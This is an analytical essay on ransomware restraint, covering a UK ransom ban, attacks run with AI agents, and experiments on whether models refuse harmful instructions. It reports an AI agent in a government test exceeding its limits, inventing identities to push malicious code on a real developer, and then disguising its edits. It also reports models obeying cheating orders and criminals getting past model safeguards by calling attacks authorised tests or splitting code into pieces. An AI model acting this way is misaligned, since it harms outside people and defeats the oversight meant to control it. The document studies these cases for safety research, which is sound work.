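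Most participants doubted that the ban on ransom payments would deter attacks. MacColl and colleagues write that criminals mostly take whatever access they can get and are unlikely to know how Britain defines critical infrastructure. The government has made it harder for them to know which infrastructure organisations the ban covers by deciding not to publish a full list. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond. In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), MacColl says criminals would probably take notice only of a full ban.

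Some of the workshop's participants came from law firms, insurers and incident-response companies that handle ransom demands, so they had an interest in the outcome. They were probably right that criminals don't choose whom to break into based on British law. But criminals also sort through their victims after gaining access, and they can then consider how likely each one is to pay. Black Basta's leader turned down a French pharmacy because "France doesn't pay". A reputation for not paying can evidently protect a victim, at least sometimes, even if the attacker knows nothing about the law behind it.

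If a ban does make attackers avoid hospitals, they may attack private companies instead. The Home Office considers this a low risk because attacks are opportunistic. That is reasonable, but it also undermines the case for the ban as a deterrent, because attackers who don't notice which victims can pay won't avoid hospitals either. The ban could still reduce the gangs' total income, though probably not by much, since Britain accounts for only a single-digit percentage of ransomware victims worldwide.

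Exemptions create another problem. Workshop participants asked what the government would do if patients were likely to die unless a hospital paid. If it allowed payment in such cases, p would be highest in the attacks that put the most lives at risk, and gangs would have a reason to make their attacks more dangerous. If it refused, patients could die because of the ban. Gangs may also sell stolen data to other buyers, and a ban on ransoms would not stop that income. RUSI describes a marketplace called Leak Bazaar, launched in March 2026 to make money from data taken in ransomware attacks.

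Two American states have already banned some ransomware payments. StateScoop reports that North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, including schools, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions. North Carolina officials told Government Technology that ruling out negotiation helped victims concentrate on restoring services, but researchers it interviewed argued that such laws would not reduce attacks. Government Technology's *banning ransomware payments brings new challenges* reports that Jen Ellis, who co-chaired the Ransomware Task Force, also thought bans by individual states were unlikely to have a big impact. Ellis was one of the three people who wrote up the RUSI workshop, so her view and the workshop's are not entirely independent.

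All of this is expert judgement and is not based on counts of attacks before and after a ban. Comparing the two states could help test whether bans redirect attackers. If they do, attacks on schools should have fallen in North Carolina relative to Florida after the laws took effect, and attacks on private companies should have risen in both.

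## What automated attacks have hit, from WannaCry to AI agents

A payment ban can steer attackers away from hospitals only if they choose their victims. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that spread automatically without anyone selecting its victims, caused one of the worst disruptions in the history of Britain's National Health Service. Gangs later went back to picking victims by hand, and since 2025 some criminals have used AI agents for parts of the work. The cases differ in who picked the victims, who could have stopped the attack and whether the attackers kept any of the usual limits.

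### Programs that spread by themselves

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human help. It started spreading on May 12, 2017, through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin for each machine. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

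That October, Britain's National Audit Office reported that the attack had disrupted about a third of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other NHS services in England, and had infected 595 GP practices. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the real total was over 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care. Qilin's deliberate attack on Synnovis in 2024 postponed fewer appointments than the NHS's estimate for WannaCry, although nobody had aimed WannaCry at the health service.

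The people behind WannaCry could have held back only before they released it. After that, the worm encrypted hospitals' computers without any attacker seeing the hospitals' names, so no one could spare a hospital out of pity, fear of the police or doubt that it would pay. The worm also had no CIS exclusion, and it hit Russia hard, including about a thousand computers at the Interior Ministry.

WannaCry contained a kind of off switch. Before encrypting anything, the program tried to reach a particular web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. The address did not exist until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered it that afternoon without knowing that this would stop the worm. The registration protected computers that WannaCry had not yet encrypted, but it couldn't unlock the others.

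The attackers would also have struggled to unlock victims' computers, because all the victims sent their money to the same three Bitcoin addresses, leaving no reliable way to tell who had paid. They collected about $140,000, or less than a dollar per infected computer. The gangs that began targeting whole organisations after 2017 earned far more by choosing their victims, which also let them spare some.

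A month after WannaCry, attackers hid a second worm, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Insurance Journal's *The AI Ransomware That Couldn't Get Paid* (2026), an opinion piece, recounts how it spread through shipping firms, drug makers and government agencies worldwide. The email address for payments stopped working within hours, and even the worm's creators could not reverse the encryption. Investigators concluded that the ransom note disguised sabotage by a state. Western governments blamed the Russian military, but NotPetya also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. If they were right, Russia's armed forces broke the rule against hitting Russian targets that Russian-speaking gangs carefully keep, probably because the military could not control where the worm went.

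### MOVEit, where people sorted the victims afterwards

In May 2023 the gang Clop, also written Cl0p, began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the program MOVEit. It did not have to select its victims, because the flaw exposed any organisation whose copy of MOVEit was reachable from the internet. People got involved afterwards, when Clop told companies to get in touch or be named on its leak site. But it reportedly said that governments, cities and police forces did not need to make contact because it had erased their data.

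This order of events allows some restraint even when the break-in is automatic, because somebody still has to decide whom to extort. But this restraint is weaker than leaving a target alone, because Clop had already taken the data and nobody outside the gang could check that it had deleted anything. Clop also gave up little by making the exemption, since governments often refuse to pay and stolen police files attract the police. Its promise did not mention hospitals, though in 2020 the gang had claimed never to attack them.

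Clop may not have kept even this limited promise. That June, Reuters reported that two US Energy Department facilities had received ransom requests. The gang may have been lying about government data, or it may have sent demands without noticing who some of the recipients were, which is plausible given its trouble managing so many victims.

### One extortionist and 17 organisations

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, to break into organisations in several countries and extort them over stolen data (Anthropic, 2025). The Japan Times (2025) puts the number of victims at at least 17. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

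On paper, DarkSide and REvil both barred their affiliates from attacking healthcare and government. This criminal observed neither limit, and he had no operator to set rules for him.

A person seems to have chosen the victims. *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, by the security company ZeroFox, describes a human directing the campaign throughout. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Both accounts can be true if Klein meant the technical steps, while the human decided whom to attack and what to demand.

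Klein also said that one person with such tools could now do what might once have needed a team. This matters more for restraint than how much of the work Claude did, because someone who works alone has no colleagues to question his choice of victim or tell him about the patients, as members of Conti and Black Basta sometimes did.

He did depend on a company, Anthropic, that could see what he was doing. It disrupted the operation, though only after it had reached at least 17 organisations. An affiliate who rents ransomware from LockBit has no supplier that wants to stop him. A criminal can avoid the developer's supervision by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A model might also refuse to help, but Claude evidently did not refuse firmly enough here.

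### JADEPUFFER and the key that nobody kept

On July 1, 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig published what it called the first documented case of ransomware run by an AI agent. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered a server through a known flaw in a program for building AI applications. The agent searched the server for passwords, then attacked a different machine that held a company's working database. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code during the operation.

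On the second machine, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, the settings that a company's programs use to find and communicate with each other. It deleted the originals, left a ransom note, and also deleted whole databases. One comment in its code described the databases as "high-ROI" (high return on investment), and another marked the largest one for deletion too.

The behaviour makes no commercial sense, even though these comments sound like the commercial explanation. A victim has no reason to pay for data that no longer exists. One comment claimed that the data was already on another server, but Clark found no evidence that anyone had copied it there. A gang that cared about income would have checked that it had a copy before deleting anything.

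Payment was also pointless because the agent's code generated a random encryption key, printed it once on the screen and never saved or sent it. Unlike DoppelPaymer's members after the Düsseldorf attack, the person behind this attack could not have handed over a key, even if he had wanted to after learning whom he had hit.

The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is also strange, because programmers' manuals have used it for years as an example address. The model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address belongs to a working wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoins in 737 transactions, and somebody has immediately moved each deposit elsewhere. Clark can't tell whether the model made up the payment details or the attacker controls the wallet.

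The opinion piece in Insurance Journal suggests that the attack was a rehearsal. On this theory, the attacker tested the break-in, which was the safe part, and deliberately left out the wallet and the stored key because they could have led the police to him. The author argues that the technical work was too precise for someone careless enough to forget the key.

That would be a good argument about a hacker who had the skill himself, but it fails for one who relies on a model for it. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks a distinctly unskilled person was directing the agent. Such a person could get competent code for every step he asked for and still not know to ask for the key, so a mistake is the simpler explanation.

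### The second JADEPUFFER attack

After Sysdig published its findings, the same attacker returned to the server he had first broken into. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) identifies him by the contact address in the ransom note, which matches the address in the earlier note. This time he had a purpose-built ransomware program called ENCFORGE. It looks for about 180 file types, including those that store trained AI models and their training data. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one of these models costs a company between $75,000 and $500,000.

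ENCFORGE handles its keys properly. It locks each run's key so that only the holder of a second, private key can recover it, as established gangs' programs do. The attacker could therefore sell the key or give it away. It is unclear whether he had planned this or learned from Sysdig, which had just published a report on what was wrong with his first attempt. ZeroFox thinks he either had ENCFORGE ready before the first attack or built it quickly with the same AI tools.

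Fixing the key made a reversal possible, but the attack left very little time to reconsider before encryption. The agent's final script first ran ENCFORGE in a test mode that scans files without encrypting them. A cautious attacker could use this mode to see what the machine holds, but the script went straight on to the real encryption without waiting for anyone to look at the results.

ENCFORGE's list of file types doesn't exclude any kind of victim either. A hospital stores a model trained to read X-rays in the same formats that an online shop uses for its models. ENCFORGE would look for both, and the file type wouldn't indicate that patients depended on the hospital's model.

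### How much of JADEPUFFER a person controlled

Clark calls JADEPUFFER "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a language model. Lyne and MacColl disagree, writing for RUSI that a human still directed the choice of targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack at every stage.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since neither thinks that an AI agent went looking for someone to extort. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen a victim. The agent also had a database administrator password that it had not found on the first server, so a person had probably obtained it earlier. Clark used "end-to-end" to mean that the model made the decisions during the break-in itself.

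They still disagree about whether a person was supervising while the agent worked. Sysdig's best evidence is a repair that took 31 seconds. The agent had created an administrator account for itself, but the login failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes. After another 19 seconds it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account and rebuilt it, and the next login worked. A person would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the fix.

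The timing shows fairly convincingly that a machine wrote the repair, but a person could still have been watching. Sysdig's record would look the same if someone had watched the whole attack and let the agent carry on. Sysdig also could not see the attacker's instructions to the agent, so it can't rule out that he told it which databases to delete.

The lost key is some evidence against close supervision, because a person who oversaw every stage and wanted to get paid had a good reason to copy the key when it appeared. But an unskilled person might have seen it without knowing what it was. RUSI's commentary gives no evidence that a human oversaw every stage, so its claim goes further than the public evidence, as does Sysdig's "end-to-end" claim.

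For a hospital, the point on which both sides agree matters more than their disagreement. The person who chose the victim could have chosen another, and could have told the agent to stop if it found medical records. But if he left the agent to work alone, nobody was there to notice anything he had not thought of in advance.

The agent itself may have been able to notice. Clark reports that it read ordinary text planted on the target, then acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. It did so again in sessions weeks apart. The planted text suggests that the first server was a honeypot. WannaCry could only check whether a web address responded, and LockBit's ransomware could only compare language settings. An agent that understands ordinary text could presumably understand a notice that a computer belongs to a children's ward, but JADEPUFFER doesn't show what an agent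 would do with that information.

### Aur0ra, where people kept the first and last steps

The gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware used AI agents for the middle of its attacks, while people still broke in at the start and released the ransomware at the end. Sophos recovered traces of the agents' work in late August 2026 from Cursor, an AI programming assistant. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that gang members gave the agents stolen logins, a target and an objective. The agents then mapped the network, searched for passwords and moved from machine to machine with little further input.

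The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that AI agents gained control of the system that manages every account in some of the ten targets' networks. Three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site.

The gang therefore still decided whom to attack and whether to encrypt, the two decisions that matter most for restraint. But agents now did the work in between, when intruders often learn what kind of organisation they have entered. Before Conti attacked Ireland's health service, its members spent weeks browsing folders and opening files. If an agent does the browsing and reports only the passwords it finds, the person who releases the ransomware may never see a patient's name.

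That ignorance would have made no difference to Conti, which attacked anyway. It would matter for someone like NN, who wanted to hand over Ascension's key once he heard what was happening there. A gang member could ask the agent to describe the victim, but nobody has to ask. The instructions Markovic quotes are about method. One tells the agent to use "less noisy" ways of getting in, and another to find the backup servers.

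The gang also had to get around the models' safeguards, which it did by describing the break-ins as authorised security tests. Conti's recruiters had given programmers a similar explanation. A programmer who worked out the truth might leave, but if an agent refuses to continue, the gang can start a new session.

### Hundreds of retailers for about $25 each

A campaign against online shops came closer to running unattended. The attacker stole card details rather than demanding ransoms, but the campaign shows how few decisions a person needs to make. Gambit, a security company, obtained the criminal's server and reconstructed his work in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026). Between September 10 and 15, 2026, he launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies. He stole more than 600,000 card numbers from two companies alone.

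By his own records, he spent an average of $25.46 per target and $79.31 on the most expensive one. If about a quarter of attacks succeed, each successful break-in costs him roughly $100. Bidding for access to ZircoDATA's network in 2024 opened at $1,500. The comparison is loose, because access to a shop's website is often worth less than access to a whole company's network, but it suggests that breaking in is getting cheaper, as well as reading stolen files.

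The criminal typed 1,951 instructions, most of them short, in 260 sessions, which Sela describes as only a few per target. In one, he told the agent to read its report on a company's weaknesses and asked whether there was "anything worth doing here". A human affiliate would have answered that question himself by looking at the company. This criminal still made the final decision, but he based it on an agent's summary, and a summary of technical weaknesses may not mention whom the company serves.

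In one case the agent destroyed the victim's data while cleaning up its traces. The criminal probably did not intend this, because card thieves usually want to stay unnoticed and a shop that loses its data will investigate. If an agent made the same mistake in a hospital, patients would face much the same danger as in a ransomware attack, but there would be no ransom note and no one to ask for a decryption key.

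### 3AM and the British schools

The most recent case is also the clearest breach of a usual limit. DarkSide, REvil and, at least by his own account, the LockBit affiliate Aleks all put education off limits, but in September 2026 an affiliate of the ransomware service 3AM spent more than a week in the network of a group of British schools. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*, reports that the affiliate stole about 40 financial files, linked three separate parts of the network to reach more schools, and encrypted 37 machines.

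Investigators at Bitdefender concluded, again mainly from timing, that a person and an AI model had shared the work. When a command failed, a new attempt followed within 40 to 101 seconds, however much the command had changed. One complete rewrite took 47 seconds, about as long as the small corrections before it. Moving on to a new task took several minutes. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu interprets this pattern as a person choosing each task and a model handling the retries.

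The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence is weaker than Sysdig's 31 seconds, because a skilled person with a collection of ready-made commands could also switch from one to another in 47 seconds. The commands contained other signs of a model, such as a mistake typical of someone writing from memory rather than from the manual. But Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, and Baciu accepts that a person may have been copying text between a chatbot and the schools' network.

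Either way, somebody appears to have come back to the keyboard between tasks for days, and it is hard to believe he never noticed that the victims were schools. The model may have made the attack faster, but the decision was still his. If the affiliate had any scruples about attacking schools, they did not stop him.

| Attack | Who chose the victims | Who could have stopped it | Was a usual limit kept? |
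|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Nobody | Its authors, before release | No |
| MOVEit | Nobody at first, then people at Clop | Clop, before making demands | Possibly, for governments |
| Claude extortion, 2025 | One person | That person or Anthropic | No |
| JADEPUFFER, first attack | A person | Whoever ran the agent, but only before encryption | Unknown |
| Aur0ra | Gang members | Gang members, at the start and before encryption | Unknown |
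| 3AM | Probably a person | The affiliate, between tasks | No |

A person seems to have chosen the victims in all four AI cases, so none of them resembles WannaCry. The agents have changed how much a person learns about a victim and how many colleagues he needs, but so far they have not taken over choosing the victims. The retail campaign came closest, because the criminal asked an agent which shops were worth his time.

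### Less predictable newcomers

Patrick Bourk of the Canadian insurance broker Navacord says in *Ransomware used to have rules. AI just blew them up* (Urosevic, 2026) that criminals have become harder to deal with. He says negotiators once knew the main gangs and could judge whether a victim would get its data back, and he recalls "a little bit of honor amongst thieves". Now, he says, negotiators face hobbyists who think they have encrypted something but "don't really know how encryption keys work".

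Bourk is repeating what negotiators told him, and he gives no figures. He blames ransomware services as much as AI, and those services were bringing in unskilled criminals years before AI agents existed. His complaint fits JADEPUFFER's lost key well, but it would also fit many incompetent attackers who wrote their own code.

ZeroFox gives two more examples. The gang FunkSec, which appeared in late 2024, seems to have written its ransomware with AI help and claimed more than 85 victims that December. It handled its keys so badly that the antivirus company Avast could release a free decryptor. Victims of another ransomware program, Sicarii, could not recover their files even with a working decryptor, because of an error that an AI tool had reportedly introduced. A hospital hit by badly made ransomware may therefore get its files back without paying or lose them permanently, and it can't know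 in advance which will happen.

FunkSec's ransom demands averaged about $10,000, too little to interest a gang with salaries to pay. Newcomers like FunkSec may therefore attack the poor clinics that established gangs have left alone.

ZeroFox argues that large ransomware services such as Qilin, Akira and LockBit will be slow to let AI agents run whole attacks, because an agent that loses decryption keys would ruin their reputation for restoring files. This caution protects the gangs' income and helps hospital patients only by chance, since Qilin could still use perfectly reliable agents to attack hospitals.

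As of early August 2026, ZeroFox had not seen anyone selling a ready-made agent for ransomware attacks. Criminals were selling chatbots without safeguards and stolen access to commercial AI models, but a buyer would still have to assemble these into a working attack. ZeroFox expected the next publicly identified case to come from an unknown or minor group rather than one of the ten biggest services.

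That forecast may reflect which attackers get found out as much as which ones use agents. Sysdig saw JADEPUFFER on what was probably a honeypot, while Gambit reconstructed the retail campaign from the criminal's own server. Two other security companies apparently studied Aur0ra through files that its members had left open on the internet. Such records come from careless attackers. ZeroFox points out that well-organised gangs have good reason to keep their agents private. If such a gang has told its agents to avoid hospitals, or to target them, outsiders would probably not know.

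## Tests of whether AI agents refuse where human accomplices might

Outsiders rarely see what a gang tells its AI agents, but researchers can give a model their own instructions and record what it does. Such tests matter because agents could replace many of the people a traditional gang needs. Conti's manager mango had 81 people on his teams, and any of them could have objected to a target, worked slowly, quit or leaked the gang's files. If an agent did their jobs, they would no longer be there to do these things, but the agent might refuse to help, which a program like WannaCry could not do.

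One person's refusal can stop an attack that needs several people, but a criminal refused by a model may be able to try again. Suppose an attack needs ten people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The attack then goes ahead only about 60% of the time. If a criminal instead works alone with a model that refuses 90% of the time, and he can keep starting new sessions, he has an 88% chance of getting help within twenty attempts, assuming each attempt is independent.

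This example exaggerates the difference, because gangs can replace a member who refuses, and a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. But replacing a person takes time and leaves someone outside the gang who knows about the attack. Starting a new session takes almost no effort, and the model usually has no record of the last one.

### People and AI models told to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how people and AI models respond to dishonest instructions. Most of their 13 experiments used a game in which a participant privately sees a die roll, reports it, and earns one cent for each point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person makes about 35 cents, while someone who always reports a six makes 60.

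The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, with three different ways of instructing the machine.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

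Anyone who wanted to cheat by writing rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a two as a six. With the dial, people could ask for more money without mentioning lies. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat less when cheating makes them feel dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them avoid that feeling. A dial with seven settings may also tempt people to pick something in the middle, but the result held when the researchers looked at the numbers reported, and again in a second experiment among people who had chosen to use the machine.

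To test obedience, the researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model, and recruited 975 others to act as the human agents. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the time. Many of the human agents reported their die rolls honestly instead, although they would have earned more by obeying. The difference remained when the human agents received the instructions written for the models and the models received those written for humans.

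A later experiment used tax reporting instead of dice rolls. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of the instructions to cheat fully. Across the two tasks, the human agents obeyed about 25 to 40% of such instructions.

People asked for about as much cheating from the models as from other people. In the dice game, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those given to models and those given to people. In the tax task, people wanted the models to declare 82.9% of their income on average and the human agents to declare 85.0%.

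### How far this applies to extortion

The volunteers are poor stand-ins for a ransomware gang. They stood to earn only cents, and nobody had selected them for willingness to break the law. An affiliate who expects most of a million-dollar ransom is probably much more obedient than they were. According to Conti's boss, Stern, most programmers stayed after they worked out what they were building. The gap in obedience between people and models is therefore likely smaller in a real gang, and might be reversed.

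The models may also refuse to help with extortion more often than they refuse to lie about dice rolls. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models obeyed less often in the tax task because tax evasion is widely known to be wrong. If so, they might obey even less often when asked to encrypt a hospital's files, but two tasks are too few to estimate how much less. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and more recent ones may behave differently.

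The finding about vague goals applies better to criminals, because it concerns the person giving the orders. The Aur0ra gang gave its agents a target and an objective and let them work out the steps. Someone who would hesitate to write "shut down the children's ward" may have no trouble writing "get administrator access and find the backups". A boss can also give vague orders to people, but people ask awkward questions, as NN did about Ascension's decryption key.

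A vague goal makes a difference only to a criminal whose conscience would otherwise trouble him. It would have made no difference to the Conti manager with the handle "target", who was looking forward to the panic in American clinics.

### An attack that nobody asked for

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could hack. AISI asked each model to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network and gave it real internet access to download tools. On July 28 AISI noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

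AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

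Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do without them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but the agent misbehaved in some runs without this mistake too. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and without the filters built into its public model, Fable 5. An ordinary criminal therefore could not simply have signed up for Mythos 5.

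Somebody had asked for the cheating in the dice game, but nobody had asked Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer, which it did to finish its task. This could be a problem even for criminals. An agent that a gang sends after an American company might attack one of the company's software suppliers on the way. If the supplier is Russian, the agent has broken the rule that Russian-speaking gangs take most seriously. The supplier could just as easily be a laboratory that several hospitals depend on.

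### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", so it may have treated them as characters in the exercise. If that was why it attacked, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of the incident, tested this by replaying the attack with the facts made clearer.

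An agent that works for a long time runs out of room for text, so it continues from a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code was due to go out. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The agent then resumed its task while another program imitated the internet, so that the agent could not hurt anyone.

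Mythos 5 continued or prepared for the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications about the victim. When the researchers instead stopped to ask the model about the attack, four clarifications were enough for it to say, more than half the time, that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed.

An order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

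Köbis and colleagues found something similar when they added short messages to the instructions in their dice game. One message reminded the models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. Another read, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The explicit ban reduced cheating the most, particularly at the end of the user's own instructions, but it did not usually eliminate it.

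These results suggest that a gang's written rule against attacking hospitals could still work when attacks are automated. An agent might even follow the rule more reliably than LockBit's affiliates followed theirs. But somebody has to write it, because the agent may not refuse on its own even when it is clear that patients will suffer. An operator who fears the Russian security services has a good reason to write a rule against attacking Russia, but an affiliate who would have felt uneasy only on seeing the name of a children's hospital has probably not written one in advance.

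### Excuses in the model's reasoning

Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For instance, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI programming assistant, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that an AI was playing the maintainer, although many real programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

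Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". It closely resembles the excuses that Sykes and Matza described in human offenders, especially the denial that anybody gets hurt. Such an excuse can be a sign of conscience in a person, but we shouldn't infer that a model has one, because there is a simpler possible explanation. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that made finishing seem acceptable. They admit that their evidence is indirect, since they did not have access to the details of training.

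The models' reasoning often contained no excuse for attacking. It referred to possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

### Why newer Claude models attacked less

To see whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on them. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

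| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
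| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate is evidence of restraint only if the model could have gone ahead. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. Opus 5.5 is better evidence of restraint because its stated reasons for not attacking were mainly the harm or the limits of the task.

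Attempts fell from 300 in 500 runs with Mythos 5 to one in 300 runs with Mythos 5.1. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to notice that they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models had become better behaved or only better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

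GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of runs, the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it had correctly concluded that there was nobody to hurt.

If a model can't tell a test from a real attack, its suspicion that it is being tested might protect real victims. Britain's National Crime Agency hoped for a similar effect when it set up fake booters to make customers wonder which ones were genuine. But a criminal can try to remove whatever makes a model suspicious. A model could also mistake a real hospital for part of an exercise, roughly as Mythos 5 did with the maintainer.

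### A hospital compared with a shop

Neither of these studies varied the kind of victim. Järviniemi and colleagues varied how clear it was that the maintainer was real, but he was always a software developer. The results therefore can't show whether a model that would attack a shop would refuse to attack a hospital.

A direct test would give an agent the same criminal task on two simulated networks that differ only in the names and documents identifying one as a hospital's and the other as a shop's. A model that refuses both tasks is following a general rule against crime, which protects the hospital without any special concern for patients. Runs in which the model has already agreed to attack the shop would be more revealing, because they would show whether any separate limit protects the hospital.

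The experiment should also vary how the agent learns about the victim. In one version the instructions would name the hospital, and in another the agent would find patient records halfway through the job, as a human intruder might. Adding irrelevant text of the same length as the records to the shop's network, much as Vetterl did with meaningless Latin, would help show whether the agent was responding to the records' content or just to extra text.

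### What a refusal depends on

A model can decide whether to refuse only from the information available to it. Criminals often tell models that an attack is an authorised security test, and a model has few ways to check. It can't phone a targeted hospital, for example, unless somebody gives it the means to. Gangs lie to their human workers too, but a programmer who thinks his work is legal can go home, read the news and change his mind.

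Whether a model refuses also depends on how much of the task it sees. A request to list the computers on a network is routine for a system administrator and looks criminal only alongside the ransom note. Black Basta's leader understood this when he told his programmer to paste code into ChatGPT in pieces. Conti did the same with human programmers by giving each of them a single module. A programmer may still work out what the code is for after a few months, but a model that starts every session afresh cannot connect the pieces it saw in earlier ones.

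Even an agent that works on the whole attack may lose track of the victim. In the July test, the original summary that the agent continued from described real people as "personas". A summary that records passwords and server addresses could leave out that the servers belong to a hospital. The researchers edited the summary to describe the victim more clearly, but whoever controls the agent can also edit it to remove him.

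The company that provides a model can see more. It can look across a customer's sessions, block requests with a filter and close the account. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, a far larger scale than that on which any ransomware operator supervises its affiliates. An initial scan had flagged the transcripts for signs of internet access, and the review looked for more incidents like four earlier ones in which a misconfigured test had connected Claude to the real internet. It found the same four and no others of similar severity.

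Such monitoring can fail because the bad arguments in Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead the person or AI model reading them. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of those four incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards may also catch an attack too late to protect the first victims, as Anthropic did in the 2025 extortion case.

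### Models that nobody is watching

None of this monitoring works once a criminal has downloaded an open-weight model. The developer can't see the hospital's name in the instructions, close the account or withdraw the model after discovering a problem. A criminal can also train the model further until it stops refusing.

AISI ran its test with the filters switched off, which left only the behaviour the model had learned in training. A criminal with an open-weight model can also run it without filters, and can change the trained behaviour as well.

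Llama 3.3, the only open-weight model in the dice experiments, refused to cheat more often than the three commercial models, so open-weight models are not necessarily more obedient when released. But one model's refusals offer little protection when criminals can choose another. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could pick an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest agents. Criminals looking for help with extortion would presumably be at least as selective.

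### Whether refusals could work better than consciences

There is a good case that automation could lead to more restraint, at least among criminals who use commercial models. The consciences of human accomplices have not protected hospitals very well. Conti's members knew they were inside a health service and attacked it anyway, and the people who leaked gangs' files did not give attacks on hospitals as their reason. If human accomplices prevented only a few attacks, a model needs to refuse only occasionally to do better.

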